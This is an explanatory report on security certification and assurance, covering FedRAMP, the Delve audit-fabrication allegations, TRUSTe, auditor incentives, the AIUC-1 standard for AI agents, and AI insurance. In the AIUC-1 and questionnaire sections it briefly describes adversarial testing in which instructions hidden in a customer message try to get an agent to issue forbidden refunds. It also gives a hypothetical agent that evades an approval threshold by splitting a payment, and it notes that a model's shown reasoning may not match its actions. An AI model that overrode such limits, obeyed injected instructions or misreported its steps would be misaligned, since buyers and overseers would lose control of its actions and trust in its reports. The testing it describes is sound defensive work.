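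A 2024 draft dropped the requirement, and European companies including Airbus and Orange protested. The Commission had requested EUCS under the Cybersecurity Act, and the scheme was still a draft when the Commission proposed overhauling that law in January 2026.

Ownership was harder to settle than security controls because it couldn't be tested. An assessor can check whether a provider encrypts its data, but governments have to decide whether an American owner is acceptable. FedRAMP also needed agreement from far fewer people, all working for the same government, while the EU had to reconcile countries whose own companies stood to gain or lose.

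Once FedRAMP was in force, the government's buying power created strong demand for authorization. By 2025, nearly 500 companies had invested heavily in the traditional process despite its cost and delays. The EU's proposed cloud certification scheme (EUCS) might not create as much demand even if the European Commission adopts it, because certification would be voluntary unless another law required it.

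### The five milestones

OMB set a deadline for demanding approval by default, but providers can still bid without it. In July 2026, Veterans Affairs said a provider did not need an existing certification to win a contract (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*).

| Milestone | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 2009–2010 | The government pushed agencies towards cloud services, and officials wanted to avoid duplicate reviews |
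| First published version | 6 January 2012 | The government released FedRAMP's baseline controls |
| First independent assessment | 2012; no exact date | The first provider won approval |
| Default demand by large buyers | June 2014 | OMB's deadline passed, though many agencies went on using unapproved services |
| First publicised failure | By March 2026; no reliable date for a first breach | Journalists reported that FedRAMP had approved a Microsoft product whose security its reviewers could not vouch for |

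## Delve, TRUSTe and the reliability of certificates

On 19 March 2026 an anonymous author, writing as DeepDelver, accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance automation, of inventing security evidence for hundreds of clients and of writing the conclusions that independent accountants should have reached themselves. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) describes working for one of those clients and comparing notes with staff at others.

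Delve started in 2023, went through the start-up programme Y Combinator in 2024 and raised $32 million in July 2025. It promised to make companies compliant in days.

### What the leaked reports contain

In December 2025 an email warned Delve's clients that anyone could open their draft audit reports through a Google spreadsheet. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed that a mistake had exposed a document with links to draft reports, but said the email's other claims were false. The dispute is over what the drafts show.

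DeepDelver searched 575 leaked files, including 494 SOC 2 reports. Of those reports, 259 were Type II, which should contain the results of an accountant's own tests.

| Text that DeepDelver searched for | Reports containing it |
|---|---|
| A sentence saying that security software scans devices automatically | 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports |
| An ungrammatical sentence about company-wide security policies | 492 of 494 SOC 2 reports |
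| A finding that no security incidents had occurred, with the same word missing | 259 of 259 Type II reports |
| A finding that no important changes in key staff had occurred | 259 of 259 Type II reports |
| A finding that no customers had left | 259 of 259 Type II reports |

The first two rows are weak evidence, because two reports can share a sentence and still differ elsewhere, and companies often use templates to describe their security. Delve blamed the similarities on standard industry templates, according to Inc.

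Templates are a poor explanation for shared findings. If each client had a 99% chance of going three months without a security incident, all 259 would do so about 7% of the time. Keeping every customer for three months is much harder for a start-up than avoiding an incident. Even if each client had a 98% chance of doing it, all 259 would succeed only about 0.5% of the time.

Some drafts already contained the accountant's opinion and test results, but still had blanks for the client's signature, company description and network diagram. DeepDelver compared drafts with signed reports at companies including Ziina and Cluely and found that only the signature had changed. This weakens the innocent explanation that Delve filled in the expected results and the accountants later tested the controls and corrected the text. According to DeepDelver, Delve had told one client that drafts were only a starting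 point.

The accountants' working papers could settle the matter, because they should record which tests each accountant ran and when. Without them, the leak is strong evidence that software produced the drafts but weaker evidence that nobody checked the final reports.

DeepDelver's other allegations rest partly on personal experience. DeepDelver says Delve supplied ready-made minutes for board meetings that never took place, and marked security training and background checks as complete for employees who had done neither. Delve also allegedly let the company publish a page of completed security measures before it had started work.

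Several of the clients sell AI products, including Bland, which makes AI phone agents, and Browser Use, whose software lets agents operate a web browser. Lovable, which builds apps from written instructions, was also a client, but a different audit firm signed its report. DeepDelver found that this firm's tests did look specific to Lovable, although the description of Lovable's security came from Delve's template.

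### Delve's answer and the consequences

Delve replied that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports. "We have never signed an audit report," it said in a blog post that Infinity Compliance quotes. The reply doesn't answer the main allegation, that accountants signed conclusions Delve had written for them.

On 3 April the founders called the exposé "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", and said it used fabricated claims and cherry-picked screenshots, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. But Kaushik conceded that Delve "grew too fast and fell short", according to Observatorio Global, a university digest of press coverage. Delve dropped some audit firms and offered clients free new audits. A company might do that because it knows the old audits were bad, or because its customers are leaving.

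Many clients were leaving Delve. Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced moves to rival platforms, and Y Combinator cut ties with Delve. Gazetteer SF contacted all 11 clients that DeepDelver had named. Only a few replied, and none defended Delve.

The legal consequences began with a breach at another company, LiteLLM, whose widely used tool connects software to AI models. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO/IEC 27001 certificate through Delve. On 27 March 2026 attackers used stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of the tool. The versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but many systems downloaded them automatically. One victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies and confirmed that the breach may have exposed user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

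ComplianceHub describes five class actions against Mercor in early April. One, an amended complaint filed in Texas on 5 April, also names Delve and LiteLLM's maker, and alleges that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports. DeepDelver counted the same number of SOC 2 files, so the complaint probably repeats the exposé rather than corroborating it. As of April, no court had ruled on the claims.

The breach does not prove that LiteLLM's audit was a sham. A rigorous accountant might have asked how LiteLLM protected the credentials it used to publish software, but might also have left them out of the sample. Heartland and Target had also passed their card-security assessments before they were breached.

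IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that clients that relied on a bad report may also be liable. A SOC 2 report is voluntary, but Delve also sold help with HIPAA, the US law on health data. A client that wrongly believed it was complying with HIPAA could face penalties.

The AICPA's new guidance for peer reviewers covers the conduct alleged in the Delve case, though it doesn't name the company. Reviewers will likely classify copied examinations as "nonconforming", meaning they broke professional standards. The accounting firm may then have to change its quality controls or pay an outsider to review its finished work, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Peer review applies only to accountants, so it can't be used to punish a software company that writes their conclusions for them.

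### Why a cheap pass sells

Delve first quoted DeepDelver's company $15,000 for SOC 2, lowered the price to $13,000 during negotiations, and then dropped it to $6,000 when the company mentioned a competitor. The $6,000 offer also included ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which security experts try to break into a system. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the company received an automated scan instead of the penetration test.

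The client knew the security policies were inaccurate but adopted them because it had no time to rewrite them. When customers sent questionnaires, Delve's software answered about 70% of the questions, often by repeating false claims from those policies. The same policies therefore undermined both the audit report and the questionnaire answers that buyers might have used to check it.

According to DeepDelver, many large customers never looked at the report and only recorded that it existed. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* describes this as turning SOC 2 into a "checkbox exercise". Other customers asked to see the penetration test or the latest risk assessment. The company couldn't produce honest versions quickly and lost several deals.

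Even a few of those stricter customers can make a thorough report worth buying. Suppose a vendor can buy a superficial report for $6,000 or a thorough one for $40,000, and has ten potential customers worth $20,000 each. If one customer reads reports carefully and rejects the superficial one, the vendor loses $20,000 but saves $34,000, so the superficial report is still the better deal. If two read carefully, the vendor loses $40,000 and should pay for the thorough one. A small minority of careful buyers can therefore protect the rest, but each has to do the reading and gets only a little of the benefit.

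The accountant has a similar problem, because a firm that reports many failures may lose the client next year.

The history of bond ratings suggests that who pays affects the result. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) examines corporate bonds from the 1970s that both Moody's and Standard & Poor's had rated. At first Moody's charged the companies issuing the bonds, while Standard & Poor's charged investors and gave lower ratings on average. When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. A change in bond quality can't easily explain this, because both agencies rated the same bonds.

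### The seal that attracted worse websites

If a certificate is easy to get, the companies with something to hide may want it most. TRUSTe sold websites a seal of approval for their privacy practices. A famous shop had little need for the seal, but an obscure site that sent spam could use it to look respectable.

Edelman (2006), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, examined which kinds of websites bought TRUSTe certificates. The study started with a list of more than 500,000 popular sites from an American internet provider. SiteAdvisor, a security company, had tested these sites for spyware and spam by downloading their programs and signing up with fresh email addresses. It rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

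A shopper who saw the seal was probably still on a safe site, since nearly 95% of TRUSTe's customers passed. But the seal should have made them slightly more suspicious.

TRUSTe could object that it certified privacy practices and never promised an absence of spyware. Its customers were also more likely to be commercial sites that collected email addresses, and so had more opportunities to misuse those addresses. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only complex commercial sites, and the TRUSTe sites still did worse. Sites with the seal of BBBOnline, a rival with somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly safer than average.

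The study shows that weak checks let bad websites buy the seal, not that buying it made a website worse. TRUSTe also rarely acted on complaints. By Edelman's count, it had received more than 3,000 since the start of 2003 and had not required any member to change its practices as a result.

In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused TRUSTe of falsely telling the public that it recertified every company each year. According to the FTC's complaint, TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also objected that TRUSTe had let customers go on describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe said it had missed less than a tenth of the reviews due.

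TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its certifications. The case ended with a binding order, which nothing against Delve had produced by April 2026, although a settlement does not establish that the charges were true. The payment came to less than $200 for each missed review, so TRUSTe still saved money if a proper review cost more than that.

### Whether certified companies have fewer breaches

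The most favourable figure comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme covering five basic technical controls, including firewalls and software updates. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's 2024 evaluation cited insurance data showing that organisations with the controls in place made 92% fewer claims.

A gap like that could come partly from the kind of organisation that applies. Suppose there are 500 careful companies, of which 2% make a claim each year, and 500 careless ones, of which 10% do. Suppose also that a certificate has no effect on security, and that 400 of the careful companies get one but only 50 of the careless ones do.

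| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Expected claims | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 400 | 50 | 13 | 2.9% |
| Not certified | 100 | 450 | 47 | 8.5% |

In this example, the certified companies make claims 66% less often even though the certificate did nothing. The real gap is larger and the controls are sensible, so Cyber Essentials probably does prevent some incidents, but we can't tell how many from the insurance figure.

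An insurer or a buyer may not mind if certification doesn't make companies more careful. If careful companies are more likely to hold a certificate, it still helps to identify them. But the lack of improvement matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to require certification, because careless companies forced to certify would stay careless.

Selection can also hide a real benefit of certification. Companies with valuable data attract more attackers and face more demands for certificates, so certified companies could have more breaches even if certification reduces their risk. They may also be better at noticing breaches, which would raise the number they record.

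Answers to questionnaires also seem to be somewhat informative. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers about security with their insurance claims. Companies that said they had hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were almost six times less likely to have had a successful attack. Two-factor login helped only when a company used it for all its important systems and data, so a buyer would learn little from a plain "yes" about it. These companies were answering a broker that could help them get insurance, and they may have been more honest than a vendor trying to make a sale.

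For SOC 2, the evidence is thinner still, because researchers can't see most of the reports.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Researchers can avoid selection by randomly assigning the kind of audit each firm receives. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this in Gujarat, India, for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as companies do for SOC 2.

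The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover a proper audit.
3. They sent a second team to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

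Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles. The researchers' own teams took measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests they were choosing numbers that would pass.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. Their skills and equipment were the same under both, so the old incentives probably caused the false reports.

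The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Better audits therefore changed what the audited companies did, which studies of security certificates have not shown.

### Which repairs have worked

Gujarat's four changes worked together, but the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Accuracy improved further in the second year, when the extra pay began, which is weak evidence that the pay helped. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

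Independent inspection can also work without private auditors. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had inspected at random with 409 similar ones that it hadn't. Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs.

In both places a regulator could punish what the inspectors found, whereas a SOC 2 report goes to customers, who may not read it. Pollution is also easier to recheck than security, because a second team can measure the same chimney with the same instrument. An accountant could repeat a test of login settings in much the same way, but not a judgement about whether managers take risk seriously.

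The evidence for other repairs is weaker. The AICPA says its enhanced oversight, in which an expert checks a peer reviewer's work, has improved quality since the mid-2010s, but the Journal of Accountancy gives no figures. BBBOnline's better results suggest that stricter entry requirements help, although its customers may have differed from TRUSTe's in other ways. Delve's free new audits would be more convincing if someone other than Delve chose the auditors.

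Under SOC 2, PCI DSS, the Cloud Security Alliance's registry and FedRAMP, a company normally hires its own assessor. Assigning assessors at random would require a central body to choose them, and established audit firms would probably resist that. Repeating a sample of completed assessments would be easier to introduce. If accountants issued 10,000 SOC 2 reports a year and a second firm repeated 2% of the examinations at $10,000 each, the repeats would cost $2 million, or $200 per report issued.

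Repeat examinations would still need to be backed by large penalties. If an accountant saves $9,000 by skipping the work on one report and has a 2% chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $450,000 for doing the work to be cheaper. TRUSTe paid roughly $200 per missed review, and at that rate skipping the work would remain very profitable.

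## AIUC-1 and certification for AI agents

In July 2025 a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The company planned to sell it alongside insurance that would pay for some failures. A SOC 2 report includes no promise to pay if the vendor's controls fail. Fortune (2025) described AIUC's business as a combination of standards, audits and liability cover.

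The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) names AIUC's founders as Rune Kvist, who had worked at the AI developer Anthropic; Brandon Wang; and Rajiv Dattani, a former insurance partner at the consultancy McKinsey. They started with $15 million, mostly from a firm run by Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub. Neely's *AIUC $40m* (2026) reports that the company had raised $40 million by September 2026.

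### What the standard requires

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board on 22 July 2026, reproduces the 15 July release. That release has 51 requirements in six domains, not counting two that AIUC has merged into others.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders test the agent's resistance to prompt injection |
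| Safety | 12 | Stop the agent from giving advice outside its job |
| Reliability | 4 | Keep the agent from using its tools without authority |
| Accountability | 15 | Plan who will do what if the agent harms a customer |
| Society | 2 | Prevent people from using the agent for cyberattacks |

Many of these requirements, such as limits on who can change the system's settings, would fit in a SOC 2 examination. The bigger difference from SOC 2 is that six of the requirements call for outsiders to test the agent at least every three months. The tests cover prompt injection and similar attacks, harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's job, invented facts, and misuse of tools. They also cover any other risks the vendor has identified, so the vendor partly decides what the testers look for.

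Some requirements are optional, so a vendor can earn a certificate without flagging risky outputs for human review, giving users a way to pause or stop the agent, or having a policy on publishing information about the system. Another requirement is for vendors to limit what they disclose about their systems, including performance figures, because attackers could use the information. A retailer choosing a refund agent would want those figures and may have to ask for them privately.

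AIUC writes the standard with advice from a group of corporate security chiefs. The group had more than 60 members in February 2026, according to Schellman (2026), and more than 250 by August, according to KPMG. Its members work for companies that might buy agents, unlike most of the contributors to the Cloud Security Alliance's 2013 paper on SOC 2. But joining an advisory group doesn't commit a company to demanding certificates from its vendors.

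AIUC aims to revise the standard every quarter. An update in early 2026 merged overlapping requirements, and the July release has two that matter most for agents that write code. One requires the vendor to keep passwords and access keys out of the agent's output and store them securely. The other requires the vendor to steer the agent away from common security flaws and unsafe software packages, such as by checking that a package exists before the agent recommends it. By comparison, the AICPA's last full revision of the SOC 2 criteria began in 2016. Frequent changes help the standard keep up with new attacks, but two vendors certified six months apart may have met different requirements, so a buyer has to check which version applied.

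### One agent, from scope to renewal

Suppose the vendor of the refund agent wants a certificate.

1. **Scope.** The vendor chooses which of its agents to certify. Schellman, a large auditing firm, says companies with several agents usually start with the riskiest. The refund agent can move money, so it would probably come before one that only summarises support tickets.
2. **Gap assessment.** AIUC's staff compare the agent with the standard, tell the vendor what is missing and help it prepare a system for testing.
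3. **Control audit.** An outside firm that AIUC has accredited checks the vendor's policies, settings and records. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* calls this the "operational controls audit".
4. **Adversarial testing.** AIUC tries to make the agent misbehave, for example by asking for a refund that the retailer's policy forbids or by hiding instructions in a customer's message.
5. **Repairs and certificate.** The vendor fixes the problems and the auditor completes a report, as Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* describes. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.
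6. **Retests and renewal.** AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the vendor goes through a new assessment each year.

Schellman says certification takes most organisations four to eight weeks. An auditor can check in that time that a control exists, but often not whether it keeps working. For example, the standard calls for quarterly reviews of access rights, and a vendor that introduced those reviews for the certificate could complete only one in eight weeks. In that respect, a first certificate is closer to a Type I report than to a Type II.

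The quarterly tests partly make up for this. If the company behind the agent's model updates it on a random day, the next test is on average about six and a half weeks away, compared with six months if the only test were annual. The vendor must also decide in advance which changes need formal approval. AIUC's examples include switching models and any change that moves the agent's test scores by 10% or more.

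### The evidence for one requirement

Requirement D003, the closest to the retailer's worries, says a vendor must stop the agent from using its tools in unauthorised ways. A companion requirement, D004, has outsiders test whether those safeguards work. AIUC's filing uses an unauthorised refund as an example. The table lists the evidence the filing mentions, with invented details for the refund agent.

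| Code | Evidence | What the refund agent's vendor might supply |
|---|---|---|
| D003.1 | Settings that restrict which tools the agent can use | The agent can issue refunds but can't change a customer's bank details |
| D003.2 | Limits on the number or value of transactions | No refund above $200, and no more than 50 an hour |
| D003.3 | Records of what the agent did with its tools | A log of every refund it attempted |
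| D003.4 (supplemental) | Human approval for sensitive actions | A manager approves any refund above $100 |
| D004.1 | Results of an outside test | A record of attempts to obtain forbidden refunds, and whether they worked |

With a questionnaire, a buyer normally gets only the vendor's claim that such a limit exists. Under AIUC-1, the auditor sees the setting, and a tester then tries to get past it. This is better evidence than most of what cloud buyers have had to rely on.

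However, the requirement does not set a maximum refund. A vendor with a $200 limit and a vendor with a $20,000 limit could both produce the evidence for D003.2. Human approval is supplemental, so a certified agent may pay large refunds without anyone checking them. The retailer can't learn the refund limit or whether a person approves large refunds from the certificate alone, so it has to ask for the underlying report.

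The logs matter because an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that the reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it took, and recommended relying instead on records of inputs, tool use, approvals and results.

The retailer's settings also matter. If AIUC tested the agent with a $200 limit and the retailer raises it to $5,000, the retailer is running an untested configuration. AIUC's own filing recommends that financial firms check each agent as they have set it up, because a vendor's certificate does not show that the buyer has configured the agent properly.

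### Who has been certified

Company announcements and one anonymous wiki name at least eight certified companies, though there may be more. The wiki, ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, dates the automation company UiPath's certificate to March 2026 and reports more than 2,000 test scenarios. In August, KPMG announced its own certificate, after more than 900 tests, and named four other holders: Fin, which handles customer service; Harvey, which does legal work; and Cursor and Lovable, which write software. Lovable had been a client of Delve until the allegations against that company, so at least one vendor obtained AIUC-1 certification soon after a bad experience with cheap compliance.

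Fieldguide (2026) announced the first AIUC-1 certificate for an audit and advisory platform. KPMG's was the first at a Big Four accounting firm. BlackLine, which sells accounting software, called itself the first certified "agentic financial operations platform" (Bramwell, 2026). Being first in a category gives a company something to advertise, but the second company gets much less publicity. Later vendors will need another reason to pay for certification, most likely a customer that requires it.

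That has yet to happen on any visible scale. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that a certificate's value will depend partly on whether the market accepts it. So far, public support has come mostly from certified vendors, auditors and industry bodies.

The number of auditors is growing. Sensiba (2026) announced that it had moved from provisional to full accreditation, and it lists Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as accredited firms. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) agreed to show AIUC-1 certificates in its STAR registry, where buyers can look them up.

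| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | AIUC launches publicly |
| 3 February 2026 | Schellman becomes the first authorised auditor |
| February 2026 | ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, gets an insurance policy through AIUC |
| March 2026 | UiPath earns a certificate |
| 6 May 2026 | Fieldguide announces its certificate |
| 30 June 2026 | The Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to the STAR registry |
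| 27 August 2026 | KPMG announces its certificate |
| 19 October 2026 | The AICPA and AIUC announce a joint offering |
| 4 November 2026 | Sensiba announces full accreditation |
| 18 November 2026 | BlackLine announces its certificate |

### The joint offering with the AICPA

The AICPA's support may matter more than any single certificate, because large buyers already ask for SOC 2 reports. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes a joint offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. According to Bramwell, the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

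SOC 2 and AIUC-1 fit together well because a SOC 2 examination can cover the company behind the agent, including staff access, backups and the handling of customer data, while AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent itself. The AICPA also gets an AI product to market quickly, whereas its revised SOC 2 criteria won't become compulsory until more than 14 months after the joint announcement, if the AICPA approves them at all.

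A buyer should still check that the SOC 2 report and the AIUC-1 certificate cover the same product, because the vendor chooses the scope of the report and which agents to certify. A vendor could have a clean SOC 2 report for its website and an AIUC-1 certificate for its refund agent, while neither covers the database that holds the agent's customer records.

The partnership may also add to the confusion over whether SOC 2 is a certification. The joint product includes a real certificate, so more buyers will probably assume the SOC 2 half is pass-or-fail too.

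Accounting firms have a commercial reason to welcome this, because several already perform AIUC-1 audits and could sell both halves to the same client. Their support is therefore weak evidence that buyers want it.

### The case for insurers

AIUC's founders think insurance can fix the incentives that make weak audits attractive. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that Benjamin Franklin reduced fires in Philadelphia through insurance that rewarded safe building and punished recklessness. (Trout was a consultant to AIUC.) Fortune reports two more of the founders' examples: the electrical testing laboratory UL, which grew out of the insurance industry, and the crash tests that car insurers developed. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kvist and Dattani presented standards, audits and insurance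 as a way to give companies the confidence to adopt agents.

The argument works if the insurer can tell safe agents from dangerous ones. Suppose a careful vendor's agent causes an average of $20,000 in claims a year, and a careless vendor's agent causes $100,000. If the insurer charges each vendor its expected claims, the careless one can save up to $80,000 a year by improving. But if the insurer can't tell them apart and insures equal numbers of each, it has to charge both $60,000, and improving saves the careless vendor nothing. The careful vendor may drop its cover rather than pay $60,000 for $20,000 of expected claims, much as sellers of good cars leave Akerlof's used-car market.

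How well an insurer can price coverage for an agent depends on what it can learn beforehand. AIUC-1 gives it test results for each agent, which is more information than most questionnaires provide. The insurer still needs claims data to learn which results predict losses, and agents are too new to have produced much.

If all eight named companies had bought cover and each had a 5% chance a year of a serious claim, there would be a 66% chance of no serious claims in the first year. If each company's chance were 1%, the figure would be 92%. A first year without claims would therefore do little to show whether the insurer had picked safe agents or been lucky.

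A larger group of customers would help, but less than it does in car insurance. Most agents run on models from a few developers, so one bad update could cause claims from many vendors at once. AIUC raised this danger when it asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage monitoring of shared models and suppliers.

Companies were already selling agents widely before ElevenLabs got its policy, so Neely's stronger version of the founders' case, "An uninsurable agent is an undeployable one," isn't true yet. Buyers may care more about insurance, but only after agents have caused some expensive failures.

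### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a more recent test of the founders' argument than Franklin's fire insurance. Ransomware claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Insurers raised their prices and asked applicants detailed questions about two-factor login, backups and other controls. Many companies probably improved their security to keep their cover, which supports the argument.

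But insurers mostly relied on the applicants' own answers. In July 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. According to Travelers, the manufacturer had said it used two-factor login for administrators' access, but it protected only its firewall that way. Travelers had discovered the problem only after the attack. The two sides soon agreed to void the policy, which left the manufacturer without cover.

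The wrong answer may have looked normal on the form. Marsh McLennan's comparison of answers with claims suggests that a plain "yes" about two-factor login is a poor basis for setting a price.

AIUC-1 should do better here, because a tester can try to get past a refund limit instead of taking the vendor's word that it works. Testers still have to repeat the test as the product changes. If the vendor removed the limit a week after the test, the insurer might not know until someone made a claim.

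Other insurers have tried to avoid covering AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for other kinds of liability cover.

The exclusions help AIUC's business, because a vendor that loses cover under its ordinary policy has more reason to buy a special one. They give much less support to the theory that insurers will reward safety, because a general exclusion applies to careful and careless vendors alike and costs an insurer far less than inspecting them.

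A buyer should also check what the new policies cover. The ElevenLabs policy covers data leaks and financial losses from invented facts, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). If a refund agent misreads a correct policy and pays the wrong customers, it isn't clear that the error counts as an invented fact. The retailer would need to see the wording, the exclusions and the maximum payment.

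### One company in several roles

Even good insurance would leave a conflict of interest, because AIUC does most of the jobs in the scheme.

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write the standard | AIUC, with advice from its consortium |
| Approve the auditors | AIUC |
| Tell the vendor what to fix before the audit | AIUC, in the gap assessment |
| Audit the vendor's controls | An accredited outside firm |
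| Test the agent | AIUC |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Arrange insurance | AIUC |
| Pay claims | AIUC's partner insurers |

Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* points out the overlap between writing the standard, accrediting auditors and selling insurance. (Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it has an interest in the subject.) It also cites reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer, which is consistent with The Star's account that large insurance companies provide the policies.

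This last detail weakens the founders' argument. Franklin's company was a mutual insurer, which its policyholders owned, so the people who set its rules also paid for one another's fires. If an agent that AIUC certified causes a large loss, its partner insurers pay. AIUC may share those losses under its contracts with them, but if it doesn't, it has less at stake than the comparison with Franklin's company suggests.

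The partner insurers could still discipline AIUC. If its certified agents produced heavy claims, the insurers would raise their prices or stop working with AIUC, which would then lose much of what makes its certificate distinctive. An accountant whose SOC 2 clients suffer breaches faces nothing comparable. But this discipline is weaker if most certified vendors don't buy insurance, because the insurers lose nothing when those vendors' agents fail, and AIUC has still collected the certification fees.

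The crash-test comparison has a similar weakness. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies," Kvist told Fortune. That is true, but the American institute funded by car insurers usually buys the cars it tests, and it doesn't sell insurance. An agent vendor chooses to apply for AIUC-1, and AIUC helps the vendor prepare before testing it. TBPN Digest reports that AIUC also used Moody's bond ratings as a model. That is an awkward choice because charging bond issuers seems to have inflated ratings.

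AIUC has answered part of this criticism. In its filing to the Financial Stability Board, it disclosed a commercial interest in outside assurance and said it had therefore not recommended a particular scheme. It wants assessors to be open about their independence, conflicts of interest and testing methods. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence", a warning that would apply to AIUC itself if it succeeds.

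The reply addresses whether AIUC's policy advice is biased, but a buyer worries that AIUC might pass a weak agent because it wants the fee or the insurance business. Other firms audit the controls, which gives some protection because an auditor could refuse to sign off if controls are missing. However, AIUC accredits those auditors, and it runs the adversarial tests that set AIUC-1 apart from earlier schemes.

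AIUC could reduce the doubt fairly cheaply by publishing how many agents fail the first attempt and letting a firm it doesn't accredit repeat a random sample of the tests. If the repeat tests gave similar results, the overlap of roles would matter much less.

### The five milestones

AIUC-1 went from launch to its first authorised auditor in a little over six months. The last two milestones remain open.

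| Milestone | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | By mid-2025 | Companies wanted to use agents but could not judge the risks or who would pay for failures |
| First published version | July 2025 | AIUC launched with AIUC-1 |
| First independent assessment | By spring 2026; no exact date | Schellman became an authorised auditor in February, and UiPath reportedly earned a certificate in March |
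| Default demand by large buyers | Not yet | Security chiefs advise on the standard, but no large buyer is known to require it of all its agent vendors |
| First publicised failure | None known | No widely reported failure has involved an agent with a current certificate |

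## Questionnaires, management standards and government schemes for AI

AIUC-1 tests the agent itself, whereas most other AI schemes examine the company that sells the agent or the model inside it. This matters to a retailer choosing a refund agent, because a well-run company can sell an unreliable agent, and a vendor can connect a safe model to a payment system with no spending limit.

| Route | What it examines | Who does the checking | Status in early December 2026 |
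|---|---|---|---|
| AI questionnaires | The organisation, with some questions about its AI products | The vendor | In use |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation | A certification body | In use |
| US government testing | The model | A centre at NIST | Three developers signed agreements in May |
| White House accord | A model developer's controls | An outside auditor or evaluator | Six companies have until 31 December to hire one |
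| US House bill | A model developer's handling of catastrophic risks | A federally licensed assessor | Discussion draft of June 2026 |

### New questions on old forms

Questionnaires were the easiest to extend to AI, because buyers and vendors already used them. In July 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance published an AI Controls Matrix with 243 controls, along with a questionnaire modelled on the CAIQ, its form for cloud providers. That October it opened STAR for AI, the part of its registry that covers AI services. A company enters at Level 1 by publishing its own answers, and can reach Level 2 by adding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The SIG and the HECVAT now have AI questions too, so banks and universities can ask about AI without sending a second form.

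Yes-or-no questions work even worse for agents than for other cloud software. A vendor could truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether a person approves every refund above $200, even if its agent can refund $600 without approval by splitting it into three payments of $200.

A retailer would learn more by asking how much the agent can refund one customer in a day without approval, what enforces that limit, and when someone last tried to get past it. If the vendor replies that the agent's instructions enforce the limit, the retailer should worry, because a prompt injection attack can sometimes override instructions. A cap in the payment system would hold regardless of what the agent did.

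The longer question takes more work to use because someone who understands agents has to read each paragraph-long answer, whereas software can compare a "yes" with an ideal response. A retailer with five vendors on its shortlist could manage that, but a bank with thousands of suppliers would probably ask the longer question only about agents that can spend money or change records.

Answers about agents also go out of date quickly. If a vendor updates its form once a year but changes the underlying model every three months, its answers describe an earlier model for nine months of the year.

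### A certificate for the organisation

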